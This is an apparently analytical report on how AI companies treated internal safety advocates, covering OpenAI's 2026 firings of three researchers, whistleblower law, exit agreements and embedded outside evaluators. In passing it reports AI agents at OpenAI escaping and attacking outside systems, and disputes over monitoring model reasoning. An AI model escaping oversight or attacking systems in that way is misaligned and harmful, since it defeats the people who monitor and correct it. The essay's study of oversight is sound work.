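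The Signal messages would be the most direct evidence, but some may no longer exist, because Signal's disappearing-messages setting deletes them from both phones. OpenAI cannot show that any missing messages contained secrets, and the researchers cannot use them to clear themselves. Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the setting as a reason for firing them, so the company may have counted the loss of the messages against them. Greenblatt, who read the messages, denies giving The Information any confidential material. He also denies receiving sensitive information from the two men, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*.

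These records would show whether the three broke a rule, but not why OpenAI chose to dismiss them. To learn why, an outsider would need to know how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened a message meant for someone else. The investigators questioned other people about the leak, and OpenAI has not said whether it disciplined any of them. Messages between the executives who made the decision would show whether any of them mentioned the researchers' campaigning.

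None of these documents is public. The public evidence consists mainly of OpenAI's statements, part of the staff memo, the researchers' letter and posts, and interviews with people who have an interest in the outcome. Thezvi wrote that the known facts fit anything from a pretext to a breach so serious that OpenAI had to fire the researchers. He suggested that the company may have said so little because explaining a dismissal had hurt it before. In 2024 it told Aschenbrenner which document had led to his dismissal for leaking, and OpenAI looked worse after he repeated the explanation in public. A company might also keep quiet for legal reasons or out of consideration for the people it fired, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of a pretext.

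The evidence is not strong enough to name a culprit, but the leak investigation was probably genuine. A news article had described the workings of OpenAI's most valuable model, and the company pursued the outsider it thought responsible. The researchers came under suspicion because, through their safety work, they had been arguing about the subject of the leak and knew the man investigators suspected. Their advocacy may therefore have led to their dismissal even if no executive meant to punish it.

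### The colleagues who stayed

In the letter, the researchers wrote that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Korbak later said that people at OpenAI had told him they feared talking to outside organisations and raising safety concerns. Wang wrote that the company was spreading "vague rumors" internally to discredit the three.

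The evidence for this chilling effect comes from the people who lost their jobs, and no current employee has confirmed it under their own name. That silence would be expected if employees were afraid, but also if most of them accepted the company's explanation. Thezvi noted that people at OpenAI offered no comment, while most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to safety organisations even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. If employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after talking to a safety organisation, but not exactly which rule they broke, they will probably stop talking to such organisations, including about matters the company would be happy for them to discuss. The researchers therefore asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess". OpenAI did not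 address this request in its public note, beyond saying that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In late October the company said it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood researchers to assess its safety systems, and in November METR was among the four organisations that received access. By then METR had hired Greenblatt. OpenAI's suspicions of him evidently did not stop it from working with METR, though the company's terms may keep him from seeing its designs. But METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the pilot's findings, so the researchers had reason to worry about how much auditors would be allowed to see.

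### Earlier warnings and the letter from Congress

Two other employees had tried a more conventional route, emailing top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The New York Times saw the emails and described them in a report from the end of September, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

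Pusateri, OpenAI's spokesman, told the Times that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, though he acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The two employees had used internal channels to give a specific warning that turned out to be right, but the company put its release schedule first. Better monitoring might have caught the attack earlier, and the company later chose to introduce much stricter monitoring. Nothing links these employees to the three whom OpenAI fired, and there is no report that it punished them.

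On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about both matters. They called Korbak, Balesni and Wang "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November.

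The deadline passed without any publicly reported answer. The lawmakers had asked roughly what an outsider would need to know to settle the case, but as members of the minority party they could not compel a reply. Casar and dozens of colleagues had already written to OpenAI and Anthropic in August about their security lapses, and in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) he complained that neither company had been as open as they had asked. The October letter noted that OpenAI's August reply had left out the two employees' warnings.

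Lawmakers learned of those warnings from the New York Times, whose sources did not have permission to speak. This counts against OpenAI's argument that employees can rely on its internal channels, because the warnings had no effect inside the company and OpenAI did not disclose them when Congress asked about its security.

Democrats may be able to press harder in 2027. They won both chambers of Congress in November and will have the power to issue subpoenas from 3 January, as Hendrix and Jackson explain in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Even a subpoena may not produce much. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court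 has yet tested the state's claims, and Pusateri said OpenAI had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

### What access to the top was worth

Korbak, Balesni and Wang had little difficulty getting senior staff to listen to them. Two of them had led one of the best-known papers on the subject, and by Balesni's account he could take a proposal to a director and a senior executive. Pachocki shared at least some of their worry about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI still released Astra on 3 September, with reasoning that was harder to read than its predecessor's. The three researchers had failed to prevent the change they cared about most before the company fired them.

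This may reflect competition more than the researchers' standing. The proposal called for an agreement with rivals, which OpenAI could not have delivered alone, and Pachocki may have thought that a company acting by itself would only fall behind. The argument may also have influenced later models more than outsiders can see. But the researchers had no authority to hold back a design while the company decided.

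A manager cannot take away an advocate's outside allies, but a current employee can work with them only on the employer's terms. Talking to METR was Korbak's job, but OpenAI decided whom he could talk to, what he could tell them and which apps he could use. It also judged whether he had complied, and it treated the way he talked to METR as grounds for firing him.

OpenAI has a serious argument for controlling information about its designs. Leaked details could help rivals copy a technique that makes models harder to monitor, which would speed up the race that the researchers wanted to prevent. Anthropic promised METR staff access much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures with them. If one of the three researchers did leak such details, most companies would have fired that person, and the case would be weak evidence about how safety advocates in particular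 are treated.

But that argument works against outside review of the decision the three were contesting. Whether a design weakens monitoring depends partly on its architecture, so an employee who wants independent experts to check the company's answer will soon come close to its most guarded secrets. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. With such rules, he would have known whether he could use Signal, and OpenAI could have cited a specific rule if he had broken it.

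## What resignations, open letters and outside pressure obtained

Some employees of AI companies have resigned or gone public, hoping to have more effect from outside than the three fired researchers had inside OpenAI. In several cases the company changed something afterwards. How much credit the advocates deserve depends on whether the change was the one they asked for, how soon it came, and what else was pushing the company in the same direction.

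### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as units that entitled the holder to a share of the company's profits. The units vested, or became the employee's own, over several years. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to sign a release in which they promised never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Its papers allowed it to cancel the vested units of anyone who refused. A researcher with $1 million in vested units therefore risked losing all of it if she wanted to remain free to criticise the company after leaving, which in Hirschman's terms would combine exit with voice.

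Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. On 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreements in Vox. Altman apologised the next day and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested units. Within a week the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. In August, Altman wrote that OpenAI had removed its clauses on revoking equity and requiring silence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

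The evidence that publicity caused this change is strong, because OpenAI dropped the terms days after the article appeared and no other event explains the timing. But the concession was easy to make. OpenAI gave up almost nothing, and engineers and salespeople had as much reason to object as safety staff did, because the clauses threatened everybody's savings. The change is also hard to reverse, since OpenAI cannot easily bind people again after releasing them in writing.

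Leike's complaint that OpenAI neglected safety and that his team struggled to get compute had a less satisfactory result. In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20% pledge. Altman reaffirmed the pledge in the same August post, but changed it to at least 20% of the company's compute for safety in general. The new version sounded larger than the 2023 pledge because it left out the words "secured to date", though it was easier to meet, since safety work can include tests and filters that OpenAI needs anyway to sell its products. Leike's resignation probably helped keep the pledge in public view, but it did not restore the research programme.

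### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles.

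| What the signatories asked for | What followed |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no withholding of vested pay as punishment | OpenAI had dropped its terms in May; Anthropic said that summer that it would stop using such clauses in severance agreements |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Since January 2026, California has required large developers to run an anonymous internal channel |
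| A culture of open criticism, provided that trade secrets stay protected | OpenAI says it welcomes concerns; the three researchers it fired say former colleagues are now afraid to raise them |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic agreed to this |

The letter's effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI had met most of the first request before the letter appeared. The anonymous channel came through legislation more than a year later, and its sponsor, California state senator Scott Wiener, had already included whistleblower protection in an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. The signatories gave lawmakers a clear statement of the problem, but they did not persuade the companies to adopt all of their requests.

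The last request was the most ambitious because a company normally decides what counts as confidential. Aschenbrenner had just lost his job over a document that he believed contained no secrets. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the letter, judged that if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leaking charge was "at best a pretext". But a company that accepted the request would be letting employees decide when its internal procedures had failed. Some would get this wrong, and the company couldn't undo the disclosure of its secrets.

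OpenAI created another channel after the attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, citing Axios, reports that any employee can now flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams. If they judge it ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish it within six business days, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases can take longer. The publication deadlines go beyond what the 2024 signatories requested. However, OpenAI's own staff assess the reports, and the process covers only incidents, so an employee who thinks a release schedule is reckless may have nothing to report until it is too late.

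### The call for slower development

In July 2026 staff of several AI laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from his research job at Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Soon afterwards Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman endorsed slower development too.

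The similar titles suggest that the staff campaign influenced at least Amodei's language. The evidence that the letter or Coxon's resignation changed his mind is weaker. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so Coxon was pressing an employer who already took the danger seriously. The attack on Hugging Face had also become widely known between the letter and the essay. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links Altman's response to the attack and to Anthropic's example. The staff contributed by having a proposal ready when events made executives receptive, but this does not prove that they could have won the endorsements without those events.

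The most concrete result was a promise of outside inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to some of its systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as the first step in the leaders' plan for pacing. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, welcomed the commitment but warned that evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight in decisions. Evaluators can tell the public how a company develops its models, but they slow development only if somebody acts on what they find.

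Amodei's endorsement also left open what Anthropic would support in law. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked for a halt to training, and would have had to prove an imminent risk in a single federal court. An order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin understood why Anthropic did not want to give wide discretion to the Trump administration, which it had been fighting, but he thought the draft would leave the company largely free to decide when to stop.

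After strong criticism online, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The criticism also led the company to promise to rewrite the section on state laws. But according to Wiblin, the company offered only to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, and his main objection was that states would lose any power to halt a dangerous project.

### What employee-level access came to mean

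Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give independent evaluators employee-like access. Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before findings are made public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). It announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

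By then Anthropic had already given METR access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies the company's terms on the grounds that much of the evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and publish their conclusions. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with that of Apollo, whose agreement with OpenAI is the best documented of the four.

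| | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people for four months | Six people, with company laptops and office space |
| Access | Material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | Internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Conversations with staff | Employees whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues |
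| Publication | Its own conclusions, though OpenAI can restrict the evidence it publishes for them | Its own assessments, without prior approval |
| Redactions | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
| Right to comment on redactions | Yes | Yes |

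The terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* apply only to METR. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish.

Apollo's access is still considerable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets, training-run results and the chance to question models partway through training. Outside investigators had much less access after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they got two days on site and later two further visits, six days in all. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement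 they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

The limits on conversation matter most to internal advocates. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with her. Employees therefore cannot warn the assessors without their managers finding out. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to one another.

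OpenAI also has a say in what Apollo can publish from authorised conversations. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can report what a researcher tells it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This would apply, for example, if a researcher told the assessors that a monitoring system was off for part of a training run. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects the company from hearsay, and a public refusal would be embarrassing. But unless Apollo could establish the fact independently, it could publish the researcher's evidence only if her employer confirmed it.

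The other three agreements are narrower or serve a different purpose. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has about six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, though a longer follow-up may come in 2027. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

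OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It points out that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but it does not show that it meets the September pledge. thezvi notes that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. All three researchers OpenAI had fired saw the terms as a retreat. Balesni recalled that auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left, and that he had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

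Apollo also compromised. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted an agreement that gave it less access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the agreement as a step towards the full arrangement and stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. An assessor that needs a company's permission to enter has much the same bargaining problem as an internal advocate, because if it refuses the terms, it learns nothing.

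Public pressure and competition with Anthropic probably got these assessors into OpenAI, but did not give anyone outside the company the power to hold Altman to his original words.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the act only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1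 billion in damage.

SB 53 would probably cover only part of a case like the October 2026 firings. Korbak and Balesni, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, seem to fit the definition of protected staff. It is less clear whether Wang does, because she was a programme manager. The act would not protect any of them for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because neither is a public authority.

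Balesni says he also raised his proposal with a senior executive and a board member, and warnings inside the company can qualify as protected reports. He would still have to show that he was reporting a specific danger, and a prediction that less readable models would be harder to supervise might be too general. If a court found that he or Korbak had made a protected report that contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. A lawsuit that got this far could also bring out the documents that the two sides describe differently.

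The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the attack have a better claim to protection under SB 53, if they held safety jobs, because they reported an existing fault to people who could fix it. The act covers such internal reports, which failed in their case, but it would not protect them for speaking to the New York Times, which brought their warning to the attention of Congress.

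SB 53 also bars contracts that prevent protected staff from making these reports, so a company could no longer use an exit agreement to stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general, though it could still try to stop her from publishing an essay. If Congress passed a bill like Anthropic's draft, which would end state requirements for safety plans and incident reports, employees would have fewer violations to report.

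A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, when they told Congress, federal agencies or their managers about violations or serious dangers from AI. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman in October 2026 asked him to promise voluntarily some of what the bill would require. The bill would not protect leaks to journalists either, and it would not settle whether workers may report to a private evaluator.

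### Pressure through the states

State officials have obtained concessions when a company needed something from them. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to make its business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have hindered the change. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose supporters include former OpenAI employees, counts 20 concessions that the two officials secured before allowing it. The campaign considers the most important to be a rule that the new corporation's directors consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security.

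An internal advocate can quote that rule to a director who mentions a launch date, but she cannot enforce it because OpenAI made the promise to the states. The former employees who joined the campaign may have helped shape the attorneys general's demands, but OpenAI agreed because the officials could object to the restructuring.

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 is a different kind of pressure because OpenAI has to respond to it even if it wants nothing from the state. Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's internal culture, but the state can win without proving that the culture was bad. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two legal claims. One is that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested models. The other is that its testing was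 a public nuisance whose potential harm outweighed its social value.

If the first claim succeeds, companies will take a greater risk when they ignore their own public statements about safety. According to The Vanguard USA, the attorney general's office contends that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or disregarded signs that its agents had escaped. If the claim succeeds, a safety researcher could tell a manager that leaving a monitor switched off would expose the company to a lawsuit. Companies might also respond by promising less.

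The state alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Any emails in which employees described the weakness beforehand, and executives replied that the schedule came first, would also help to prove this. This gives executives a reason to act on written warnings, but also a reason to discourage people from writing them.

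California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents OpenAI has reported, penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000, which is little for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state's other requests matter more. It wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

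Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The New York Times report on the two employees' warnings, reprinted by the Pan-African News Wire, gives him some support. It says that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models attacked outside systems. Staff pressure contributed at most indirectly to the suit, because its central facts came from the attack and OpenAI's own disclosures.

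### Is pressure good value?

Wiblin argues that staff who object, resign or speak out, together with journalists and expert critics, have a "pretty remarkable" record of success for the modest effort involved. He thinks this is because many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid that staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He adds that pressure can work within days, while a law may take years, and that AI is moving too fast to wait.

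The exit agreements are good evidence for his view. One refusal to sign and one well-documented article ended a practice that affected everyone who left OpenAI. The response to Anthropic's draft bill was also quick, though incomplete. But successes are easier to remember than open letters that changed nothing, and an organiser can more easily call the effort modest than someone like Kokotajlo, who was prepared to give up most of his family's money.

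Critics can also object that this strategy depends on the press. Reporters could explain the exit agreements in a sentence and had documents to prove the story. A dispute over how much of a model's reasoning people can read is harder to explain, and the evidence is usually secret. Private warnings often had no effect. Independent security researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded them. The details of a promise may also come out after most people have stopped following the story.

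A company's fear of losing talent gives employees equally uneven power. It helps people with skills the company is struggling to recruit, especially when many colleagues share their grievance. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, nearly the whole staff threatened to leave, and the board gave way. Far fewer people would resign over an evaluator's access to Slack. Google did not reinstate Gebru even after thousands of people signed a letter supporting her.

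The threat of resignation may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic already uses AI to speed up model development considerably, according to a report that Boise State Public Radio mentions. A company that needs fewer researchers loses less when some of them leave in protest. Skilled people are still scarce enough to make executives listen, so employees have a reason to use their bargaining power now on commitments that would outlast it, such as written rules on contact with evaluators and legal protection for people who use those rules.

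## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Advocates choosing what to bargain for need to know what defeated earlier ones. The table compares nine of the episodes on the five questions from the opening section, and its last column rates the public evidence about the company's motive. "Strong" means a record from the time shows managers giving their reasons inside the company. "Moderate" means dates, documents or the company's later conduct favour one explanation. "Weak" means outsiders have little beyond the parties' own accounts.

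| Case | Request | Power behind it | What the company did | Reason it gave | What replaced the person or team | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gebru and Mitchell, 2020–21 | To publish a paper and learn who had judged it | Reputation, outside supporters | Dismissed both leaders | Gebru resigned; Mitchell broke security rules | The team stayed, in a new centre under Croak | Moderate for Gebru, since the order to withdraw the paper came before the emails Google objected to; weak for Mitchell |
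| Microsoft, ethics and society, 2020–23 | Protection for living artists, among other changes | Persuasion | Moved most members, laid off the last seven | Specialists work better inside product groups | The rules office and embedded staff | Strong for the transfers, which a manager explained on a recording; weak for the layoffs |
| Twitter, ethics team, 2022 | Changes to photo cropping; research on the timeline | Executives' support, freedom to publish | Laid off nearly everyone | Losses of over $4 million a day | No known successor | Moderate for cost; weak on why it kept so few of this team |
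| Meta, Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Attention to harm in product design | Persuasion | Disbanded it; most members were likely to move | Groups for particular issues would do better | Those groups | Weak |
| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Use of its bias test | A budget, a senior founding head | Split it between two groups | More resources for generative AI | Its former members, in their new groups | Moderate, since most staff went where Meta said it was investing |
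| OpenAI, superalignment, 2023–24 | The compute OpenAI had promised | A public pledge, a co-founder | Refused extra compute; dissolved the team after its leaders resigned | Closer integration with research | Research under Schulman; a board committee | Weak: insiders described the refusals but not the reasons |
| OpenAI, Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Better protection against theft | Access to the board | Dismissed him | Leaking | Not known | Weak: nearly all of it comes from him |
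| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2026 | Tests and safeguards at set thresholds | Published rules, test results | Divided the work among specialists; denies disbanding the team | Deeper integration | Specialists under the head of safety | Weak: even the closure is in dispute |
| OpenAI, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Readable model reasoning; slower development | Access to leaders, outside allies | Dismissed them | Mishandling sensitive information | Not known | Weak: the accounts conflict and the records are private |

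Companies that closed a team usually said they had found a better way to organise the work, while those that dismissed someone cited that person's conduct. Outsiders can rarely check either explanation. The public knows most about the Google and Microsoft cases because internal emails and a recording reached journalists.

### Ordinary working conditions

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) helps show how unusual these nine cases were. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Fourteen were working on responsible AI alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. The interviewees most commonly described employers that acted only after bad publicity or pressure from regulators. By October 2020 some of the 26 had left their employers. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's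 four authors and then at the consulting firm Accenture, went on to run Twitter's ethics team.

Ali and colleagues drew on 25 interviews and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars in 2022. Their findings on reorganisation show how a company can weaken ethics work without closing a team. James, the intern who had three bosses in three months, could not find out what earlier staff had learned, knowledge that might have kept him from repeating their projects. He thought managers rearranged staff the way they test changes to a website, keeping any change that slightly improved the numbers.

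*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), whose title abbreviates "responsible AI", uses observation as well as interviews. In 2023 its researchers sat in on three meetings of a technology organisation's central governance team and eight project team meetings. They also followed four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found that resistance from the people who were supposed to use them was a more pressing problem. Because the researchers watched the meetings, this finding depends less on ethics workers' own view of their colleagues, though it comes from a single organisation.

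The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Several research teams may have interviewed staff at the same large firms, so the number of studies doesn't show how many companies did this.

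Deng and colleagues also found progress. In the earlier studies, the work mostly depended on individual advocates who improvised, but studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated jobs and established fairness tests, and in some companies good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets. Researchers on one project interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Routine ethics work therefore seems to have spread while some of the best-known groups were losing people.

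We can learn little from these studies about the company where most of the recent cases occurred. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers still need to study, and suspect that conditions there differ from those at older technology companies.

### Advisers without a veto

Perhaps the advocates lost because they could give advice but not block decisions. If so, we would expect managers to overrule them however good their evidence is, and staff who can stop a launch to do better. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Microsoft's researchers predicted the complaints about its image generator but could not make the company adopt their remedies. Facebook's engineers could ignore the Responsible AI team's test for bias, but not the policy staff, who could hold up a model's release. The superalignment team needed processors more than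 a veto, but it too depended on someone else's approval.

Twitter does not fit this explanation, because its managers had largely taken the ethics team's advice on cropping before the company changed hands. Meta is a more serious problem for it, because the company automated much of its privacy and integrity reviewers' work even though they could refuse a launch. Formal authority did not save OpenAI's board in 2023 either.

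The lack of a veto is also a poor explanation for why some companies went on to close their ethics teams, though it explains well why advocates lose particular disputes. Most ethics staff have no veto, including those whose teams survive, and a company that can ignore its advisers has little reason to get rid of them.

When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, they divided the participants into 13 groups and asked them to redesign an imaginary company. Several groups wanted to give a veto to people at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to committees and board members, and wanted nobody to be able to overrule a decision to stop. None of the nine cases came close to this, though the nearest is OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious training runs.

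### Cost cutting

If companies closed these teams to save money, we would expect them to have done so in lean periods and to have cut ethics staff by roughly the same proportion as other staff. The timing often fits. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies closed or sharply reduced their AI ethics and trust-and-safety teams during the layoffs of 2022–23. The proportions are harder to explain as cost-cutting.

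| Company | Ethics or safety staff who lost their jobs | All staff who lost their jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, November 2022 | Nearly the whole ethics team | About half |
| Meta, September–November 2022 | Unknown; most of the two dozen in Responsible Innovation were likely to move | 13% |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | All seven remaining members of ethics and society | Less than 5% |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | None when the team closed; about 25 people moved | No general layoff |

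The share of its ethics staff that Microsoft laid off depends on who is counted. The seven people laid off were the whole team in March 2023, about 23% of the 30 people it had in 2020, and about 2% of the nearly 350 people Microsoft said were working on responsible AI in May 2023. By the last count, ethics staff were less likely to lose their jobs than the average employee. Microsoft's critics use the first figure, and both it and the last are accurate. A fair comparison would track everyone who did this kind of work before the layoffs, but no company has published that data.

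Cost-cutting explains little about what happened at Google in 2020 or OpenAI in 2024, since neither company was shrinking. It fits Twitter best, but Twitter's ethics team lost about twice as large a share of its staff as the company as a whole, so the company's financial losses explain when it cut staff better than whom it cut.

Ethics staff are vulnerable when managers choose which jobs to cut, because they can rarely show how much money their work is worth, while a manager can easily see what an advertising engineer brings in. James worked at a company that earned its money from engagement, and he had to look for proof that it would lose more by leaving a feature unrestricted than by restricting it. He told Ali and colleagues that he never saw anyone find such proof while he worked there.

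### Dependence on one sponsor

A team that depends on one powerful person can be expected to weaken soon after that person loses influence. OpenAI's superalignment team is the clearest example. Most of the insiders who discussed the timing said its shortage of compute worsened after Sutskever lost his influence.

The departures at OpenAI follow the same order. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had left by mid-May 2024. Six of them, including the two whom OpenAI fired, left between February and April, before Sutskever and Leike resigned. Three of ten contributors to a grants programme the team had announced in December 2023 were still at the company. Aschenbrenner, one of the two people fired, was an ally of Sutskever, and Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* describes the firings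 as among the first known staff changes after Altman regained his board seat. These departures are consistent with a team losing its protection, but also with researchers losing confidence in the company for other reasons, as Kokotajlo said he had.

Elsewhere the pattern is weaker. Twitter's new owner cut the ethics team about a week after its most senior supporter, the chief executive, left, but was cutting half of the company anyway. Mike Schroepfer, who had set up Meta's Responsible AI team and argued for keeping it, had stepped down as chief technology officer before the company split up the team. At Google, Samy Bengio was still in his job and supported Gebru when his own manager bypassed him.

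It is also easy to confuse cause and effect. Leike led the superalignment team and resigned partly because it was already losing out within the company, so his departure was as much a result of the team's decline as a cause of it. Sutskever's case is more informative because he lost his standing in a fight over the chief executive, which was not directly about the team's budget.

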